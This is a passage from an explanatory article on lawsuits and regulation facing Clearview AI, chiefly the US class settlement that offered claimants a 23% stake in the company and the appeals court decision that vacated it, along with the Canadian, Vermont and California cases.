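Campaigners have since filed a criminal complaint in Austria. A criminal case could put pressure on Clearview's managers, particularly if they want to travel to Europe, even though the company has no assets there. But a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and it does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

The EU's AI Act also specifically prohibits building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which is almost exactly Clearview's method. Regulators applying that ban would not need to argue about legitimate interests or what people have made public. But they would still have to enforce it against a company with no presence in the EU, so the ban is more likely to deter a European imitator than Clearview. Privacy International also warned that the act's exemptions for national security and immigration could still give companies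 a reason to build such tools for governments.

A Canadian lawsuit relies on copyright instead. Ha Vi Doan, a Quebec resident who takes portraits and posts many of them online, wants to sue on behalf of Canadian photographers whose pictures Clearview copied, seeking damages and the removal of the photographs. In 2023 the Federal Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action because photographers had no workable way to find out whether they belonged to the class. They could not see the database, and Clearview's withdrawal from Canada had made it harder for Canadians to sue because the company no longer answered their queries.

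Doan proposed that photographers could ask Clearview whether it had their pictures. The first judge thought this would make the case one that people had to opt into, which the court's rules do not allow. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed on 16 July 2025 in *Doan v. Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A photographer who never asked would still be in the class, so asking was only a way to check. The court sent the question of whether to approve the class action back to the Federal Court, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court of Appeal remits proposed class action against Clearview AI*.

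If Doan wins, her award may be easier to enforce than the European fines. The barrier the 2021 study described applies to penalties owed to a government, but damages would be owed to the photographers. Doan would probably still need an American court to make Clearview pay.

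## Why were people offered a stake in Clearview, and why did a court undo the deal?

On 12 June 2024, Clearview and the lawyers for people in its database asked a federal judge in Chicago to approve an unusual settlement of the American class actions. Instead of paying cash, the company would promise the people suing it a share of its future value. Hill reported the deal the next day in The New York Times, under the headline "Clearview AI Used Your Face. Now You May Get a Stake in the Company". The lawyer Jay Edelson called the arrangement a "future stakes settlement", and *Injury Equity* (2025), Margaret Schaack's University of Chicago law review article about the case, cites Hill's report for the name.

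The claimants would have had a right to a payment equal to 23% of Clearview's value if the company went public or somebody bought it. They would not have received shares.

### Who was suing, and for what

Clearview had asked for the federal suits to be combined. A judicial panel sent nine of them to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in January 2021 and two more that June, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), the opinion in which she later approved the deal. The defendants included Clearview's founders and Macy's, a department store chain and former customer that the plaintiffs wanted to treat as the representative of all Clearview's private clients.

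The nationwide class included everyone who had lived in the United States since July 2017 and whose face was in the database, which meant almost anyone with a picture online. Members of four state subclasses had further claims, and the settlement gave them more shares of the money.

| Where the claimant had lived | Main legal claims | Shares each |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | BIPA | 10 |
| California | Unfair competition, commercial use of a person's likeness, privacy under the state constitution | 5 |
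| New York | Use of a person's picture without written consent | 5 |
| Virginia | Use of a person's picture without written consent, computer trespass | 5 |
| Anywhere else | Unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview should hand over profits it made unfairly | 1 |

Coleman thought this order matched the strength of the claims. BIPA was the only one of these laws written for biometric data. She called the claims from the other three states "more square-peg-round-hole in nature", because no court had yet entered judgment on such a theory in a facial recognition case. The unjust enrichment claim was even weaker.

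### Why Clearview offered a stake instead of cash

The two sides first tried to settle in mid-2022, with a retired federal judge, Wayne Andersen, as mediator. The talks failed because the plaintiffs insisted on a large payment and Clearview said it could not afford one. When they met again in February 2023, both sides accepted from the start that the class would have to take a stake in the company.

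Andersen, who had seen Clearview's financial records, told the court that the company might run out of money before a trial ended. Even at trial, the class might have won very little. Some investors held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, secured on Clearview's technology. In a bankruptcy, those investors would have been paid before the class. Jon Loevy, the class's lead lawyer, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that Clearview "did not have anywhere near the cash to pay fair compensation".

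Other accounts made Clearview sound more prosperous. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company was "growing quite quickly" (Swift, Panichi and Cropp, 2024, *Clearview AI founder Hoan Ton-That on weathering a global regulatory storm*). That August he told Inc. magazine that its annual revenue could reach $1 billion or $2 billion within five or ten years. Schaack noted that police searches had doubled in a year to two million, and that state attorneys general questioned whether the company's finances were as bad as it claimed.

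A start-up can grow quickly and still be short of cash. Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business* reported that Clearview's lawyer told Coleman the company had revenue but "not enough revenue to explode yet". Andersen's view is somewhat credible because he was neutral and had seen the figures. But the financial documents were confidential, so the people giving up their claims had to take his word for it.

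### What a claim might have paid

The settlement set the class's stake at 23% of Clearview as of 6 September 2023. New investment could shrink that percentage, but only on the same terms as the founders' shares. If Clearview was not sold and did not go public, another retired judge, Sidney Schenkier, would decide what to do on the class's behalf. He could sell the right to the payment to an outside buyer or, until 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

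The lawyers for the class estimated that Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024, so the 23% stake was worth $51.75 million. Their 39.1% fee would have taken about $20.2 million and left $31.5 million for claimants. If, for example, 100,000 people had claimed at each of the three levels, together they would have held 1.6 million shares worth about $19.70 each. Before other costs, an Illinois claimant would have received about $197, a claimant from California, New York or Virginia about $98, and anyone else about $20.

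The company handling the claims expected only 65,000 to 125,000 people to file. With 125,000 claims split evenly among the three levels, the payments would have been about $473, $236 and $47. More claims would have meant smaller payments, averaging about 30 cents if 100 million people had filed.

In return, class members would have given up their claims against Clearview, its founders and Macy's, which was not contributing any money. Coleman accepted the release of Macy's because the evidence showed that the company had never held the faceprints itself. The deal would have put no new limits on Clearview, which could have kept scraping photographs and selling searches to the police.

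### Should victims profit from Clearview's growth?

Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected through the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They argued that the settlement made people "endorse the very activity that they alleged was unlawful", according to Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Class members would be paid more if Clearview sold more access to their faces. Another class member, Lee, told the court, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt", and wanted the company's conduct to stop.

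Bankruptcy might not have ended the use of Clearview's technology, because the noteholders had a claim on it and could have sold it or found someone else to run it. The class would then have lost its money without getting anybody out of the database.

Schaack saw some merit in tying the payment to Clearview's success. Every new customer can search for the same people again, so a payment that grows with the business also grows with the harm, which a one-off sum in 2024 could not have done. She also argued that such deals make it worthwhile for lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to sue start-ups with little cash. But a class that benefits from a company's growth has less reason to demand changes that would reduce the company's profits.

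She concluded that Coleman should not have approved the settlement as written, though a better version might have been acceptable. One problem was that later investors often insist on being paid before the founders, so treating the class like the founders gave it limited protection. Another was that Schenkier did not appear to have a background in start-up finance. Schaack also wanted class members to be able to sell their shares of the settlement to one another, so that anyone who disliked depending on Clearview could take some money and leave.

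The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. They said it had "severe flaws", according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024), and that class members might end up with nothing. On appeal, 24 states and the District asked for an injunction or, failing that, a nationwide opt-out, as Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported. But the states wanted much less than the class members who hoped Clearview would go under, and had told Coleman that they did not want to stop the police from using the database.

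### Why Coleman approved it

Coleman approved the settlement on 20 March 2025. She compared it with earlier BIPA settlements, in which Facebook had paid $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million. Clearview's $51.75 million fell within that range and was 23% of the company's value, whereas the others had each given up 1% or less of theirs. The percentage makes the deal look generous mainly because Clearview is tiny compared with those companies. It does show that the class could not have taken much more without scaring off the investors any payment depended on.

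She also counted the lack of opposition in the deal's favour. By the claims company's estimate, advertisements had reached about 70% of American adults, yet there were only 16 objections, and 1,008 people asked to be left out. The small number of objections is weak evidence of approval. Clearview doesn't know the names of the people in its database, so nobody could write to them directly, and most people who scroll past a banner advertisement don't form an opinion of the settlement.

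The deal included no injunction, and Coleman said BIPA could add little to the ACLU settlement's ban on private sales. She told the objectors to look to legislatures for broader protection. By then, Clearview had extended its opt-out form to residents of 12 states because those states had passed privacy laws. At a hearing in January, Coleman had been more sympathetic to complaints about the form, saying that people "have to put their face into the system" to get out of it.

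### Why the appeals court reversed her

Weissman and Claypool appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* that at the hearing on 28 January 2026, the judges expressed misgivings about the deal but pressed the objectors' lawyer on what alternative would be fair if Clearview might go bankrupt.

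The court vacated the approval on 13 July 2026, but it rejected the objectors' two main complaints about the terms. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, wrote for all three judges that a payment tied to a company's value is always uncertain, and that the realistic alternative here was a serious risk of bankruptcy. An injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, because Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model. The nationwide class would have found an injunction especially hard to win, since unjust enrichment law varies by state and usually leads to an award of money.

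Hamilton called the moral objections "thoughtful" but gave them little weight because the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. He left the wider argument about facial recognition to legislatures, and noted that New York's state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill the month before. The settlement did not appear to give up claims under laws passed later.

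The judges vacated the approval because of how the settlement divided the money. Once Clearview had agreed to a fixed percentage, a larger share for one group meant less for the others. All four people who approved the deal on behalf of the class belonged to a state subclass, so each stood to receive five or ten shares. The people who would receive only one share had no representative or lawyer bargaining solely for their group.

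In the hypothetical above, giving nationwide-only claimants two shares instead of one would have raised their payments from about $20 to $37 and cut an Illinois claimant's from $197 to $185. A lawyer for the nationwide-only claimants would have had good reason to ask for the second share, which a representative from Illinois had a small reason to refuse.

Coleman had dismissed this objection as a general concern without evidence, and said the ratios reflected the strength of each group's claims. Hamilton agreed that the Illinois claims were probably the strongest and the nationwide ones the weakest. But that ranking does not show whether the right ratio is ten to one, five to one or something else. The judges said they could not tell whether the division was fair, because the people who fared worst had not taken part in the bargaining. They also said equal shares would have been unfair to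 Illinois residents.

Hamilton also raised a concern about who had agreed to the deal. All eight original class representatives had refused it, including David Mutnick, who had filed the first federal suit. By then they were no longer clients of Loevy's firm, because their lawyer had left the firm and taken them with him. The firm brought in four new representatives in May 2024, a month before it asked Coleman to approve the settlement.

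The firm strongly implied that the refusals came from the lawyers' disagreements over strategy. It said some of the other lawyers had proposed settling for an injunction alone and using the available cash for legal fees, while others had proposed bankrupting Clearview through further litigation or pursuing its customers. That account came from the side that wanted the settlement approved. Hamilton called the replacement of all eight a potential "red flag" and told the district court to examine the reasons if the parties reach another deal.

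He was also troubled that Coleman had never looked at Clearview's revenue figures. Without a sale or public offering, Schenkier would probably have had to demand the 17% of revenue before his deadline, so the class was most likely to be paid that way. For that payment to match the $51.75 million estimate, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue between March 2025 and September 2027, or roughly $120 million a year. Its contract with ICE, its biggest federal customer, is worth at most $9.2 million over about two years. Unless its sales to state and local police are far larger, the cash option would have paid much less than the figure Coleman relied on.

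### What can happen now

The case is back in the district court, and no replacement settlement appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Public Citizen's clients won the appeal, but the parties could still propose another stake in Clearview, the kind of payment those clients objected to. The parties would need a separate representative and lawyer for people who belong only to the nationwide class, but not for each state. The district court would also have to examine the revenue figures itself.

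Hamilton also called Schaack's idea of letting class members sell their shares to one another "an intriguing possible solution" for people who want to be paid without waiting for Clearview to succeed. If the parties cannot agree, the 11 suits can continue, and any that survive the remaining pretrial stages would return to the courts where they began. Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had been setting aside money for the revenue option since March 2025, but class members have no right to collect it because the approval was vacated.

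### The Vermont and California cases

Vermont's attorney general led the states' opposition to the class settlement and has also sued Clearview in Vermont courts. In December 2023, Judge Helen Toor refused to decide the original 2020 suit in the state's favour without a trial. She wrote that technology and "the norms of society" were changing too quickly for her to settle what was unfair from the filings alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023). A court later dismissed that suit because the state had filed it in the wrong place.

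Attorney General Charity Clark refiled Vermont's lawsuit against Clearview in April 2025, this time in the county where her office is based. According to *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2025), Vermont strictly limits its own police's use of biometric data, but Clearview sells Vermonters' data to federal agencies and other states' police. The state asked the court to order Clearview to delete the data, compensate consumers and pay civil penalties.

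Judge Daniel Richardson of Vermont Superior Court dismissed the new case, *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, on 15 December 2025. He considered whether a state court has power over a company that has no office in the state, does no business with its residents and does not target particular people there. He found that Clearview "conducts no substantial business in Vermont and never has", VTDigger reported. Collecting Vermonters' faces was not enough to give the court power over the company. In the ACLU case, by contrast, Clearview had sold its service in Illinois. Richardson did not decide whether the database broke Vermont's consumer protection law.

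The California case, Renderos v. Clearview AI, is much closer to a trial. Steven Renderos, three other people and two activist groups, Mijente Support Committee and NorCal Resist, are suing Clearview and several law enforcement agencies. *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)*, a page from their lawyers at Just Futures Law, says the plaintiffs' activities expose them to retaliation by ICE and the police. The plaintiffs want an injunction, which the class settlement did not offer, and they rely partly on the right to privacy in California's constitution.

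The federal court handling the class actions returned the case to California's courts in March 2022. Clearview then tried to end it under a state law against suits meant to suppress speech, making a version of the free speech argument it had used in Illinois. The trial judge refused in November 2022. An appeals court agreed, holding that the law did not protect Clearview's creation of a searchable database for the police, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court*.

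Swift (2025) reported in *Clearview AI faces 2027 privacy jury trial in California* that that appeal delayed the case by two and a half years. A judge in Oakland has set the trial for 1 March 2027. It would be the first jury trial in a case against Clearview.
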